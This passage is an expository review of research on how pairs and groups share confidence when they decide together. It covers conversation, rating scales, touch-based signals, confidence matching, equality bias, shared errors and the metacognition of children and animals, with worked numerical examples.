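Fusaroli and colleagues studied how partners dealt with this in *Coming to Terms* (2012), using conversations recorded by Bahrami and colleagues. Partners readily adapted to each other's way of speaking. Becoming more alike in general did not help them, but the more closely they matched the words useful for the task, the better they performed. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* reports that the language partners used for confidence became more similar over time. They had time to develop it, since *Joint perceptual decision-making* (Abney, Dale and colleagues, 2014) puts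 the whole sequence of joint decisions at about 60 to 90 minutes.

*Does interaction matter?* (Bang, Fusaroli and colleagues, 2014) gives an example of matching. Pairs in which both partners used grades of "sure", such as "slightly sure" and "very sure", did better than pairs in which one partner used these and the other talked about what they "knew". These sets of expressions had 18 items on average, so ordinary language could make finer distinctions than a short rating scale.

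A shared vocabulary probably makes confidence easier to compare, but the evidence is correlational. Partners who already understood each other well might perform better and also settle on common words sooner. An experimenter would have to give some pairs a shared vocabulary and others none to separate these explanations.

### Talking or using a scale

Researchers can also impose a shared scale on a pair. Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2012), in *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition*, tested this with pairs of very unequal partners. They used a preliminary test to identify the less sensitive member of each pair, then added noise to that person's display on every trial. Fifteen pairs talked when they disagreed. In another 15 pairs, the partners could not talk or see each other. Each partner instead moved a marker along a line, left for the first display or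 right for the second, and showed greater confidence by placing it further from the centre, up to five steps away. When they disagreed, one partner saw both markers and decided for the pair.

The pairs that talked did significantly worse than their better member, but the pairs that used the scale did not, and the difference between the two groups was significant.

The loss among the pairs that talked is harder to explain than the one in 2010. In the 2010 study, the noise moved at random between partners, so neither could know whose display was worse on a given trial. In the later study, the same person was at a disadvantage throughout, and both partners received feedback on every trial. Because the feedback showed them who was less reliable, they could have avoided a loss by always following the better partner. An inability to separate the strength of an impression from its reliability therefore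 cannot be the whole explanation.

Bahrami and colleagues suggest that conversation introduces egocentric biases. Speakers overestimate how clearly they have expressed themselves, and listeners interpret what they hear from their own point of view. A weak partner may also want to contribute, and a strong one may feel obliged to treat the weak one as an equal. The experiment does not show which of these mattered, because the scale not only replaced words with numbers but also kept the partners apart and let one decide without persuading the other.

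When partners were similar, talking worked better than the scale. A second experiment compared pairs that could talk, use the scale, do both or do neither, all without added noise. Only the pairs that could talk gained reliably. Those that used only the scale came close to a significant gain, and those that did both gained less than those that only talked. The scale made people rate their own experience on every trial, and Bahrami and colleagues cite research on introspection to explain why that might interfere. The comparison is limited because they took two of the four groups from the 2010 study instead of assigning people to all four at random.

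### Taking the more confident answer

If the more confident partner should always decide, a computer could compare two people's confidence ratings and choose an answer without any discussion. The psychologist Asher Koriat tested this rule in 2012 on people who never met. He paired participants of similar accuracy after they had answered, took the more confident answer on each trial, and found that these artificial pairs did better than either member.

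Bang and colleagues tested the rule against 29 real pairs of varying similarity from the 2012 study. Of these, 14 had used only the scale and 15 could also talk. Each person had rated his confidence before the joint decision, so the researchers could compare the pair's decision with the one the rule would have made.

The rule produced a gain only when the weaker partner was more than about 0.6 times as sensitive as the other. The threshold in the model is lower, at 0.41, but the model assumes that people report their ratios perfectly. These people did not, and the association between their confidence and being right averaged only 0.16, on a scale where 0 is none and 1 is perfect.

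When the ratio was above about 0.8, the rule did as well as the real pairs. Below that, the real pairs did better, and their advantage grew as the partners became less alike. Bang and colleagues think that people consider how credible their partner's confidence is, whereas the rule treats every rating as equally credible. In support of this, they found that pairs tended to follow the partner whose confidence better separated his right answers from his wrong ones.

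The researchers also adjusted the confidence ratings so that both partners had the same average and spread. This helped slightly when the partners were similar, because it removed differences in how they used the scale. It hurt slightly when they were dissimilar, because part of the difference in their confidence reflected how often each was right. If Anna is right more often than Ben, she should also be more confident on average.

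A rule that took the faster answer did much worse and produced a gain for only five of the 29 pairs. People tend to answer faster when they are more confident, but speed was evidently a noisy guide to confidence. A programming error also made some recorded times too long, which may have weakened the rule further.

### Deciding by touch

Partners can also show their confidence through their movements. In *Haptic communication optimises joint decisions and affords implicit confidence sharing* (Pezzulo, Roche and Saint-Bauzel, 2021), partners in a similar task each moved a handle left for the first display or right for the second. When they disagreed, a motor linked the handles so that each could feel how hard the other was pushing. A curtain and noise in their headphones kept them from seeing or hearing each other.

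The results closely resembled those for pairs that talked. Pairs did better than their better member when the ratio of their sensitivities, r, was above 0.4 and worse when it was below. The fitted line was 0.66 + 0.64r, which puts the break-even ratio at about 0.53, though the margin of error includes 0.41. Joint decisions took just under three seconds on average, compared with about 14 seconds for the five pairs from the earlier research with available times.

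The person who moved first got their way in about two-thirds of the joint decisions. The handle's initial direction, measured 5 per cent of the way along its path, predicted 89 per cent of the joint decisions. The partner who prevailed also pushed harder, with an average peak force of 0.75 newtons against the other partner's 0.43. Joint decisions took over three times as long as individual ones, which Pezzulo and colleagues take as evidence that the partners were negotiating rather than just giving way to whoever moved first.

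They infer that force and timing carried information about confidence, partly because more confident people responded faster in other studies. Coucke, Heinrich and colleagues (2024), in *Action-based confidence sharing and collective decision making*, recorded both confidence and movement. Groups of two to four people saw four patches, and each person privately chose the odd one out and rated their confidence. They then decided together by sliding their fingers across a touchscreen until all of them reached the same target. When the group ended up at the right target, confident people got there fastest if they had chosen it and slowest if they had chosen another. The group was also more likely to adopt the choices of more confident people, though less so in larger groups.

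These groups were more accurate than their average member but less accurate on average than their best. Only 11 of the 44 beat their best member, and how similar the members were in accuracy did not predict which groups did. This is a demanding comparison, because the best of several people over 64 trials has probably been a little lucky. Still, expressing confidence through movement does not always make a group better than its best member.

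Shea and colleagues argue that people need conscious metacognition to put information about reliability into a form that others can use. In the touch experiment, partners did about as well by pushing a handle as others had done by talking. They may have been well aware of how sure they were, but they did not have to put it into words. But a handle can show only which of two options a person prefers and how strongly, so Anna could not have used one to tell Ben about the street lamp.

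### Pairs gain more when their confidence is informative

The formula (s₁ + s₂)/√2 includes how well each partner sees the target, but it assumes that both report their confidence accurately. In *The Perceptual and Social Components of Metacognition*, Pescetelli, Rees and Bahrami (2016) tested whether differences in how well partners can judge their own answers matter.

Because measures of metacognition depend on task performance, Pescetelli and colleagues held performance constant. They made the target fainter after a run of right answers and stronger after a wrong one, separately for each person, which kept everyone at about 71 per cent correct. Sixteen pairs took part. Each person bet between 20 pence and £1 on their own answer, and the two then discussed a joint answer and bet. The size of the bets measured confidence.

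Pairs whose bets better separated right from wrong answers gained more from working together, with a correlation of 0.59. This measure of gain was less strict than collective benefit because it compared the pair with its members' average. With only 16 pairs, the 95 per cent interval for the correlation runs from about 0.13 to 0.84, so metacognitive sensitivity could matter a lot or only a little. The correlation is still the most direct evidence that a pair gains from its members' ability to judge their own answers, separately from their ability at the task.

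The joint bets also show how the partners combined their confidence. They tended to settle between their individual bets when they disagreed, and they raised them when they agreed. Adding the two bets, with opposite signs for opposite answers, came closest to matching what the pairs earned. For example, if Anna bets 60 pence on the first display and Ben bets 20 pence on the second, this rule puts 40 pence on the first. If both choose the first, it puts 80 pence on it. The pairs did not follow this rule exactly, but it resembles the addition in the weighted confidence model.

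They were right to become more confident when they agreed. Two people who are each right 70 per cent of the time, with independent errors, will both be right on 49 per cent of trials and both wrong on 9 per cent. When they agree, they are therefore right 49 times out of 58, or 84 per cent of the time.

When they disagreed, however, the larger bet carried more weight. The partner who had earned more money did not gain influence, and if anything, the better judge lost influence over time. Earnings depended largely on how well a person's bets matched their accuracy, so partners apparently did not learn whose confidence deserved more trust.

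This seems to contradict Bang and colleagues, who found that pairs tended to follow the partner with the more credible confidence. One likely reason is that the partners in that study differed in accuracy. Someone who sees the target better will usually also score higher on metacognitive sensitivity, so a partner could have followed them merely because they were right more often. Pescetelli and colleagues removed the difference in accuracy, and people then relied on the size of the bet. People may therefore be able to notice who is right more often, but not who is better at knowing when they are right.

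### From faint targets to richer tasks

The model is unusually well suited to faint targets because two people's visual errors are largely independent. In other tasks, partners often make the same mistakes because they have read the same things or learned the same methods. If Anna and Ben both saw the car under the orange street lamp, they may both be wrong about its colour, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

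If the errors in the two ratios in the derivation above have a correlation of ρ, their sum has variance 2(1 + ρ) instead of 2, and the pair's sensitivity becomes (s₁ + s₂)/√(2(1 + ρ)). When ρ is 0.5, two equal partners gain only 15 per cent instead of 41, and the break-even ratio rises from 0.41 to 0.73. A pair that shares many of its sources therefore has less to gain and needs to be more evenly matched to benefit.

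Confidence may also be less reliable outside perception. Bang and colleagues note that people tend to be underconfident about what they perceive and overconfident about what they know. But they also cite evidence that the two kinds of confidence have a common basis, so they expect that taking the more confident answer will work for questions of knowledge too, with some exceptions.

The participants in these experiments were not very varied either. Every participant in Bahrami's 2012 study and in Pescetelli's was a man, and the members of each pair knew each other. The touch experiment is reassuring because its results were similar, even though half of its pairs were a man and a woman and the partners were not friends.

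In *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2025) gave 105 pairs of students reasoning problems that each had a single right answer. The students completed patterns of abstract figures, chose DVD players to fit a customer's requirements and solved number puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. Pairs got 70 per cent of the number puzzles right, while their members averaged 48 per cent alone. On the DVD-player problems, pairs got 74 per cent right, compared with 58 per cent for their members alone.

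These gains are less impressive than they look. Blanchard and colleagues compared each pair's score with the average of its two members' scores, so a pair that always followed its better member would also have shown a gain. On both tests, the students also answered each question alone before answering it again with their partner, so some might have corrected their answers on the second attempt without help.

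Blanchard and colleagues combined each pair's scores on three tests into a single measure and looked for what predicted it. With the other factors held constant, a difference of one standard deviation in the members' average ability went with a difference of about a third of a standard deviation in the pair's score, and average confidence mattered about as much. Both were measured when the members worked alone. Social sensitivity, measured as the ability to recognise emotions in pictures of faces, had a smaller effect, about a fifth of a standard deviation. How equally the partners shared the talking made no difference.

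A well-known 2010 study by Anita Woolley and colleagues found instead that members' intelligence mattered little to a group's performance, and that social sensitivity and equal turn-taking mattered more. Blanchard and colleagues point out that Woolley's groups were larger and that many of their tasks, such as planning a shopping trip, had no single right answer. Both studies may be correct about the tasks they used.

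In an exploratory analysis, Blanchard and colleagues also sorted their pairs into three types. In about a third of the pairs, both members had moderate ability but did much better together than alone, and the talking was less evenly shared than in the weakest pairs. The more knowledgeable partner may have taken the lead, which would be a sensible way to weight unequal judgements, but the researchers did not test this directly.

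Pairs of generally confident people did better, but this doesn't test the weighted confidence model, which concerns whether a person is more confident when right than when wrong. On reasoning problems, partners can also share their reasons, which is better than sharing confidence alone. In one of the puzzles, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Suppose Anna is certain that the ball costs 10 cents, and Ben hesitantly suggests 5. A rule that takes the more confident answer would choose Anna's. In a conversation, Ben can point out that if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat alone would cost $1.10, and Anna can check this however unsure he sounds.

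## How shared confidence misleads pairs and groups

In the bat-and-ball puzzle, a pair that trusted confidence would have accepted Anna's wrong answer. Pairs can go wrong even when both partners are honest and want to be right. They may change how they express their confidence, give confidence the wrong weight, or feel sure for reasons that have little to do with the truth.

### Partners who match their confidence

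Partners who make many decisions together tend to converge on the same average confidence. Dan Bang and others described this confidence matching in 2017. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* describes their experiment, in which each person saw the partner's answer and confidence on a screen, and a computer took the more confident answer as the joint decision. People's confidence was closer to their partner's than when they worked alone, and feedback strengthened the effect.

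Matching average confidence helps partners who are equally accurate but use the confidence scale differently. Suppose Anna and Ben are naming the colours of passing cars. Anna sees half the cars clearly and is right about 95 per cent of those, but only 75 per cent of the rest, and she reports these figures as her confidence. Ben is just as accurate, and his clear views come independently of hers, but he modestly reports 70 and 50 per cent. If the pair takes the more confident answer, it will always follow Anna, because her lowest confidence is higher than Ben's highest. If they match their average confidence, the pair will follow whoever has the clear view when only one of them does.

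The result is different if Ben gives lower confidence ratings because he knows less. Suppose he is right 75 per cent of the time with a clear view and 55 per cent with a poor one, and his ratings match those figures. The pair then loses nothing by always following Anna. After the two match each other's confidence, each says "85" with a clear view and "65" with a poor one. When their views are both clear or both poor, the ratings tie and the pair has to pick at random, so it follows Ben too often.

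| | Pair right before matching | Pair right after matching |
|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate, but Ben understates his confidence | 85% | 90% |
| Anna more accurate, and both well calibrated | 85% | 80% |

Bang and colleagues saw a weaker version of this pattern in 2014 when they used a computer to rescale partners' confidence ratings. Matching confidence is still a reasonable strategy for two people who don't know which of them is better.

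People who match a partner's confidence may actually become more or less sure, or they may only change what they say. Friedemann, Bang and Yeung, in *Normative and Informational Confidence Matching*, tried to distinguish these possibilities in two online experiments with 29 and 59 people. Participants judged which of two boxes held more dots and rated their confidence from 50 to 100 per cent. They believed their two partners were earlier participants, but both were computer programs. Each program was right about 80 per cent of the time, but one averaged 67 per cent confidence and the other 92.

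Participants reported confidence 4.5 to 7.5 percentage points higher with the overconfident partner. They were only about five points more confident in right answers than in wrong ones. A listener comparing ratings would therefore have learned about as much about the speaker's earlier partner as about whether the answer was right.

On a third of the trials, participants could look at an easier version of the dots before answering. Friedemann and colleagues used this choice as a sign of private confidence, since someone who feels sure has less reason to look again. In one session, participants received no feedback, and the partner's confidence was a useful clue to how hard the task was. In the other, they received feedback on every trial, and the more confident answer counted for both partners. This gave them a reason to adjust their ratings so that neither partner always prevailed.

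Without feedback, participants' wish to look again changed with their stated confidence, as it would if their actual confidence had changed. With feedback, participants with an overconfident partner looked again more often than their stated confidence would suggest, so they seem to have raised their ratings without feeling surer. This evidence is only suggestive, because the partner's direct effect on looking again was not significant in any single condition.

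In the eLife study *Interpersonal alignment of neural evidence accumulation to social exchange of confidence*, 12 people and then another 15 judged which way a cloud of dots was moving while researchers recorded their pupils and brain activity. When their partner, a computer program, was confident, participants answered faster and more confidently but no more accurately. Their pupils were also smaller between trials, which other research links to lower uncertainty.

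The researchers explain this with a model in which evidence for "left" races against evidence for "right", and the winning side determines the answer. A partner's confidence on the previous trial gives both sides the same extra push. The race then ends sooner and with a wider gap, which represents higher confidence in the model, but the push does not favour the correct side. Two simulated partners with this mechanism came to match each other's confidence without any strategy. In the human recordings, a brain signal associated with the build-up of evidence rose faster with a confident partner, though only the second group showed this clearly.

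Participants in this study received feedback, and the more confident answer was always chosen, much as in the session where Friedemann and colleagues found a change only in what people said. Pupil size suggests that people felt surer, but their choices about looking again suggest that they did not. Pupil size also varies with effort, surprise and arousal, so it cannot settle whether they felt surer.

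Partners also match each other's confidence when they talk. In the 2026 study of trait confidence, 105 pairs answered general knowledge questions alone, after seeing each other's ratings, or after a discussion. Matching here meant that partners' confidence grew closer on a particular question. It happened quickly with and without talking, but it was associated with gains in accuracy only when partners saw just each other's answers and ratings. Talking produced the most accurate decisions, and this advantage apparently came from exchanging reasons, since matching did not account for it.

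The same article cites research showing that the less confident partner usually gains more confidence than the other loses. A pair can therefore become more confident on average without learning anything. Partners can avoid this on the current question by writing down their confidence before seeing each other's, but previous ratings can still influence them. Someone who keeps a record of both partners' answers can correct for that influence by checking how often each partner is right at each level of confidence.

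### Giving the weaker partner an equal say

Partners can also misuse confidence that they have reported well. *Equality bias impairs collective decision-making across cultures* (Mahmoodi, Bang and colleagues, 2015) estimates how much weight members of pairs in Denmark, Iran and China gave their partner's opinion and compares it with the weight that the partner's reliability justified. The less accurate partners gave the other's opinion too little weight, and the more accurate ones gave it too much. Both behaved as if they were about equally competent, which Mahmoodi and colleagues call equality bias.

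Suppose Anna is right 80 per cent of the time and Ben 60 per cent, with independent errors and no information about confidence. They disagree on 44 per cent of trials, and Anna is right in 73 per cent of those disagreements. The pair is right 80 per cent of the time if it always follows Anna, but 70 per cent if they take turns deciding.

Medical Xpress' *Assumptions of equality lead to poorer group decisions* (2015) reports no significant differences between the three countries studied and calls the bias apparently universal. That claim is too broad for a study of only three countries, and Pacific Standard's *There’s a Name for Why We Give Too Much Weight* notes that every participant was a man. But the bias did persist even when the pairs could see a running tally of each other's accuracy and when they earned money for correct answers.

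A person who has seen only a few of his partner's answers should assume that the two of them are fairly similar in ability, because a short run of successes may be luck. That caution is hard to justify with a tally over 256 trials, so it is less likely to explain why partners give each other's opinions equal weight. *Making better decisions in groups* suggests that equal weighting may help people avoid conflict or share responsibility for a difficult decision. In either case, partners would have a goal other than accuracy, and feedback about accuracy would not change their minds.

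The less accurate partner needs to listen more and the more accurate one less, so making both defer less is not enough. *Oxytocin Effect on Collective Decision Making* describes earlier research in which testosterone made both partners favour their own opinions, and the pair's performance fell further. In the oxytocin trial, the researchers expected the hormone to harm the pair by making both partners more deferential. They found no such harm, and about 50 minutes after the dose, the less accurate partner listened more and the more accurate one less. They found this shift by searching the data for an effect of timing, so it may be due to chance.

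Some groups appear to ignore their members' confidence. *Wisdom of crowds and collective decision-making in a survival situation* describes 25 groups that solved a survival problem by agreeing on a ranking. The researchers looked for the weighting of members' confidence that best reproduced each group's ranking. For 64 per cent of the groups, the best weighting was zero. Members might have relied on arguments instead, or thrown away useful information.

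### When the surer answer is usually the wrong one

Koriat's artificial pairs gained from taking the more confident answer because it was usually right. On questions that most people get wrong, this rule reduced accuracy, and following the less confident person worked better. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* notes that people who work together still rely on confidence in such cases, so they do worse together than alone.

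According to Koriat, as summarised by Blanchard and colleagues, confidence tracks how likely a person is to give the same answer again. On most questions, the answer people would repeat is also the right one. An exception is the question of whether Rome or New York is further north. Rome is, although its mild winters suggest the opposite.

A small model shows how such a question misleads a pair. Suppose each person thinks of three considerations, each with a 70 per cent chance of favouring New York. People give the answer that most of their considerations favour, and feel sure only if all three agree. Then 78 per cent will say New York and 22 per cent will say Rome, the correct answer. Of those who say New York, 44 per cent will feel sure, compared with 13 per cent of those who say Rome. If two such people take the more confident answer and choose at random when they tie, they will be right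 16 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for one person alone. If the considerations had favoured Rome to the same degree, the pair would have been right 84 per cent of the time and one person 78 per cent. In both cases, the pair is more likely than one person to give the answer most people favour.

Nobody in this example has misjudged their own thinking. The considerations each person draws on do agree, but people share the same misleading ones. Taking the less confident answer would solve this problem but cause more errors on ordinary questions, and a pair rarely knows which sort of question it faces. The partners can still ask each other for reasons. "It snows in New York" is an argument about climate, and a partner who notices this may think to check a map.

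### How confidence wins influence

Most listeners cannot check whether a speaker's confidence has been accurate in the past. Gradassi, van den Bos and Molleman (2026), in *Own and others' confidence in social information use*, tested how much listeners rely on that confidence anyway. In the first of two experiments, 203 people saw a picture of a group of animals for six seconds and estimated how many there were. They then saw another person's estimate and confidence and could revise their own. In the second, 213 people predicted the 2020 presidential vote in various American states. Participants did not learn how accurate anyone was until the end.

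Gradassi and colleagues measured influence as how far a person moved towards someone else's estimate, as a share of the distance between the two estimates. If Anna first says 60, sees that Ben has said 80, and changes her answer to 70, Ben's influence on her is 0.5. On average, participants moved only 0.37 of the way in the first experiment and 0.30 in the second.

A confident peer moved participants further, especially when they were unsure themselves. In the first experiment, the peer's confidence added 0.12 to an unsure participant's adjustment and 0.05 to a confident participant's. In the second, it added 0.08 and 0.05. Participants copied their peer outright in only 8 or 9 per cent of rounds, and a small group did most of the copying.

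Averaging two estimates, an adjustment of 0.5, is usually sensible for someone who doesn't know which is better. Unsure participants who saw a confident peer adjusted by 0.5 in the first experiment and 0.37 in the second, so the peer's confidence mostly corrected their habit of giving other people's estimates too little weight. Gradassi and colleagues warn that unsure people are vulnerable to speakers who overstate their confidence to gain influence, though no speakers in their experiments did this deliberately. This vulnerability also matters for people who consult a language model whose answers express too much confidence.

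In Kappes (2020), participants saw how much money another person had bet on a judgement, but the size of the bet influenced them less when that person disagreed with them. This suggests that a confident person can more easily strengthen a view they share than weaken one they oppose. In the election experiment, too, people moved slightly further towards peers who predicted the same winner.

When a pair always adopts the more confident answer, each partner has a reason to overstate their confidence. If both say "100" every time, their ratings no longer help them choose between their answers. One remedy is to pay people by the Brier score, as Friedemann and colleagues did in the session without feedback. Suppose Ben thinks he has a 60 per cent chance of being right. If he says "60", his expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. If he says "90", it rises to 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² =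 0.33, so he does best by saying what he believes. Ordinary conversation has no such penalty, except that people may remember who was confident but wrong.

### Facts that only one person knows

Confidence also cannot make up for a fact that nobody mentions. In 1985, Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of students to choose between imaginary candidates for student president. When every member had read everything about the candidates, most groups chose the best one. Stasser and Titus then divided the best candidate's strengths among the members of other groups, so that each member knew only some of them. Although these groups collectively had all the facts they needed, most chose someone else.

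Suppose four neighbours have to choose a builder. They all know the same three strengths of the first builder. The second has four strengths, but each neighbour knows a different one. Each neighbour therefore knows of more strengths in the first builder, so they all prefer him before they talk. If they then compare their confidence, they will only become surer of the worse choice.

Discussion has trouble correcting this because a fact is more likely to come up when more people know it. If each neighbour has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any fact she knows, a fact that all four know has a 76 per cent chance of coming up (1 − 0.7⁴), compared with 30 per cent for a fact that only one knows. On average, they will hear 2.3 of the first builder's three strengths and 1.2 of the second's four.

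The neighbours would do better to list what each of them knows before anyone names a preferred builder. If they all name the same one first, they may see little reason to keep talking.

### Agreement between people who make the same mistakes

Two people who are each right 70 per cent of the time are right 84 per cent of the time when they agree, but only if their errors are independent. Suppose Anna and Ben always see passing cars under the same orange street lamp, and its light always leads them to the same answer about a car's colour. Each is still right for 70 per cent of the cars, but their agreement doesn't make their answer more likely to be right.

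Anna and Ben will go wrong if they treat each other as independent witnesses. Anna is 70 per cent sure, so the odds that she is right are 7 to 3, or 2.33. Ben agrees and says he is also 70 per cent sure, so she multiplies her odds by his and gets 5.44, a probability of 84 per cent. Ben does the same. If each then hears that the other is now 84 per cent sure and counts this as fresh evidence, the odds become 5.44², or about 30.

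| | Confidence of each | Answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Before they talk | 70% | 70% |
| After one exchange | 84% | 70% |
| After two exchanges | 97% | 70% |

Their second mistake, counting the same opinion again, would make them overconfident even if they had started with independent views. The first mistake also matters when they share only some of their evidence. If they share evidence on 60 per cent of the cars and judge the rest independently, their agreed answers are right 74 per cent of the time, but one exchange would still raise their confidence to 84 per cent.

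Shared errors also distort people's views of who is reliable. Without feedback, a person can judge an adviser by whether the adviser agrees with her when she feels sure. Pescetelli (2017), in *On the Use of Metacognitive Signals to Navigate the Social World*, found that people could detect small differences between advisers this way, as long as the advisers judged independently. When the advisers' judgments were not independent, people systematically misjudged whom to trust. Anna, for example, would come to value Ben's opinion because the lamp misleads them both in the same way.

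Independence matters even more in a larger group. If 15 people are each right 70 per cent of the time, their majority is right 95 per cent of the time when they judge independently, but only 70 per cent of the time when they all rely on the same evidence. The Condorcet jury theorem describes this gain from combining independent judgements, and *Agents seeking long-term access to the wisdom of the crowd* points out that the theorem fails when people choose one after another and can see earlier choices. Wanting to stay in the group's favour reduces the majority's accuracy further.

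Discussion can create shared errors that did not exist before. *The functional aspects of selective exposure for collective decision-making under social influence* describes simulations in which people repeatedly adjust their opinions to those around them. Each person's opinion improves at first, but the opinions become alike faster than they become accurate. The group ends up no better than one "moderately competent" individual. A group can prevent some of this by collecting everyone's judgement before discussion begins, but this does not correct errors that people already share because they saw the same misleading evidence.

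### Deciding for other people

A person's stated confidence can also depend on whether their decision affects others. Bao, Edelson and Hare (2026), in *Deciding for others alters metacognition leading to responsibility aversion*, asked people which of two circles contained more dots. A correct answer earned points either for the participant alone or for the participant and three other group members. People were just as accurate when they decided for the group, but they reported less confidence.

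Bao and colleagues ruled out several explanations. The effect appeared whether people saw the dots for 0.7 seconds or for as long as they liked, although the evidence was weaker in the second case. To test whether people wrongly thought they did worse for the group, the researchers gave another 108 people feedback after every answer and a summary after every ten. Feedback removed the general underconfidence people had shown when deciding for themselves, but the gap between deciding for themselves and deciding for the group remained. Larger rewards didn't explain the effect either, because quadrupling the points when people played only for themselves made them slower but no less confident.

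Shared confidence could mislead a pair whose partners have different responsibilities. Suppose Anna is responsible for the result and Ben is only giving his opinion. With the same evidence, she will tend to sound less sure than he does, so a pair that goes with the more confident partner will choose his answer too often.

In another version, participants could leave the decision to a panel of experts. When the panel was right 90 per cent of the time, they delegated more often when deciding for the group than for themselves, but this difference did not appear when the panel was right 70 per cent of the time. The drop in confidence was enough to account for the extra delegation, which may even have helped, because most participants were generally too reluctant to delegate. Lower confidence does more harm when it keeps a good judge from speaking up than when someone better is available to decide.

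### Faults in the report and faults in its use

To decide what needs fixing, we can compare the pair with an imaginary listener who knows each partner's track record and combines their confidence ratings perfectly. If this listener could outperform the pair, the ratings contained information that the partners failed to use.

When people match a partner's confidence, the confidence they report changes but still carries much of the information about whether they are right. In experiments by Friedemann and colleagues, the area that measures metacognitive sensitivity was 0.66 or 0.67 with either partner. Ratings moved up or down as a whole but separated right answers from wrong ones as well as before. A listener who knew about the shift could subtract it. A listener could also correct for the effect of responsibility, which lowered confidence in Bao and colleagues' analysis without making it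 much noisier.

Pairs could partly recover even the loss that Bahrami and colleagues found between unequal partners if the same partner were always the noisier one. A listener who had learned from past answers how noisy each partner was could divide each reported ratio, x/σ, by σ again to give each impression its ideal weight.

Mahmoodi's pairs could see a tally of each partner's accuracy and did not act on it, so equality bias is a failure to use available information. Such pairs may do better to agree beforehand on a rule for combining their answers, or to let someone else combine them. Correlated errors also mislead people who report their confidence perfectly, but such a tally would not reveal these errors. To detect them, Anna and Ben would need to know how often they are wrong together, or ask each other where they were standing.

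Koriat's reversal is harder to correct. Even if Anna has an excellent record and her confidence is usually justified, she will still be sure, wrongly, that New York is further north than Rome. Ben can't tell from her general record that he should give her confidence less weight on this question.

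## Whether explicit metacognition arose for cooperation

Frith's account and its 2014 successor suggest three claims about explicit metacognition, the kind that lets people say how sure they are. It helps people cooperate, no other animal has it, and it arose, through genes or culture, because it helped people cooperate. None of these claims follows from the others. For example, reading helps drivers follow road signs, and no other animal reads, but people could read long before cars existed.

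The claim that explicit metacognition helps people cooperate has the best support. In several experiments, pairs who could share their confidence outperformed their better member, as long as the partners were similar enough. Shea and colleagues also cite evidence that mock jurors consider a witness's confidence and how well it matches the witness's accuracy. But the known benefit is to joint decisions, and Friedemann and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether sharing confidence also makes people better at a task, or at judging themselves, when they work alone.

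### Three-year-olds who admit that they don't know

If explicit metacognition is mainly for communication, young children might show it first when someone needs their advice. Psychologists have usually tested it with a question the adult already knows the answer to. An experimenter shows a child three toys, hides one in a box without showing her which, and asks whether she knows what is inside. Many children up to six say they know, and name a toy. They do much better if they have never seen the toys.

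In *Three‐year‐old Children Make Explicit Metacognitive Judgments*, Meyer, Proft and colleagues (2026) tested 195 children in four studies. In three of the studies, the child had a partner who needed help. In a warm-up, the children learned that it was all right not to know. An experimenter then hid one of three toy animals in a three-sided box and left. The partner would win a sticker for naming the animal correctly, so she asked the child, who sat at either a clear or a blurry window. She always followed the child's advice.

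In Study 1a, the researchers counted any sign of doubt, even an attempt to peek into the box. In Study 1b, they counted only a "no" or a shake of the head when the partner asked "Do you know which animal it is?" At the blurry window, three-year-olds admitted their ignorance in 81 per cent of trials and five-year-olds in 61 per cent, although one might expect older children to do better.

The two control studies tested only three-year-olds. Study 2 replaced the blurry window with an opaque side, because the blur might have reminded children that they could not see properly. Study 3 also used the opaque side but removed the partner, so the experimenter who had hidden the toy asked the question herself.

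| Study | Who asked | What the child faced | Admitted ignorance | Denied knowing when the window was clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1b | A partner who needed the answer | Blurry window | 81% | 2% |
| 2 | A partner who needed the answer | Opaque side | 63% | 3% |
| 3 | The experimenter who hid the toy | Opaque side | 45% | 5% |

Meyer and colleagues call the evidence from the control studies mixed. The rate fell when they removed the partner, as the social account predicts, but the difference between Studies 2 and 3 was not statistically significant. Children in Study 3 also did better than those in two earlier experiments without a partner, who admitted ignorance in 22 and 30 per cent of trials, so something other than the partner must have helped them. The box itself may have helped, since children who had sat at both sides could easily compare knowing with not knowing.

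About 90 per cent of the correct admissions in the studies with a partner, and about 70 per cent in Study 3, came in reply to the first question, so the children were not just changing their answers because an adult had repeated the question.

Removing the partner left the child with no one to help, but it also made the question insincere, because the person asking already knew the answer. A sincere question might produce the same result without any joint task, in which case the result would be about how children understand questions. To separate these explanations, the researchers would need a condition in which someone wants to know the answer but does not depend on the child for a reward.

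The studies show that some three-year-olds can report their own ignorance without training, years earlier than many psychologists had thought. Shea and colleagues would expect such an early start if selection had worked mainly on genes. But three-year-olds have already talked a great deal with adults, so their success doesn't rule out learning.

### What animals do when they are unsure

Animals cannot tell an experimenter how sure they are, so researchers give them ways to show it through their choices. In an opt-out test, an animal can skip a difficult choice and take a smaller, guaranteed reward. In a wagering test, it chooses and then bets more or less on being right. Several species use these options much as an unsure person would.

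*From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition* (Proust, 2019) describes an experiment in which monkeys earned tokens by judging whether patterns were sparse or dense. They lost all their tokens if they made a single mistake. After seeing a pattern, they could cash in their tokens before answering, but they then had to wait. They tended to cash in when they were unsure.

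An animal could behave like this by learning which patterns tend to end badly, but a study of rats makes that explanation less likely. The rats smelled a mixture of odours, chose which one was stronger and then waited several seconds for a reward, though they could give up and start again. The same mixture sometimes led to a right choice and sometimes to a wrong one, so the rats could not have learned from its history of rewards which trials to abandon. They still tended to abandon the uncertain ones. The activity of about a fifth of the neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, predicted whether the choice was correct.

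Shea and colleagues accept that such animals have metacognition, because they use information about the reliability of their own processing. But they count it as system 1, because simple learning from reward could produce it. Suppose a signal in a rat's brain is strong after good choices. If waiting has usually brought a reward when the signal was strong, the rat will learn to wait when it is strong again, without having to work out what the signal means.

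They also propose a test that could prove them wrong. Researchers would train an animal to bet on its choices and then reverse the rule, so that the animal gains by seeking the reward after choices that are probably wrong. An animal with system 2 metacognition should be able to learn the new rule. Slow trial and error might eventually produce the same behaviour, though, so success would be more convincing if the animal switched quickly or applied the new rule to a different task.

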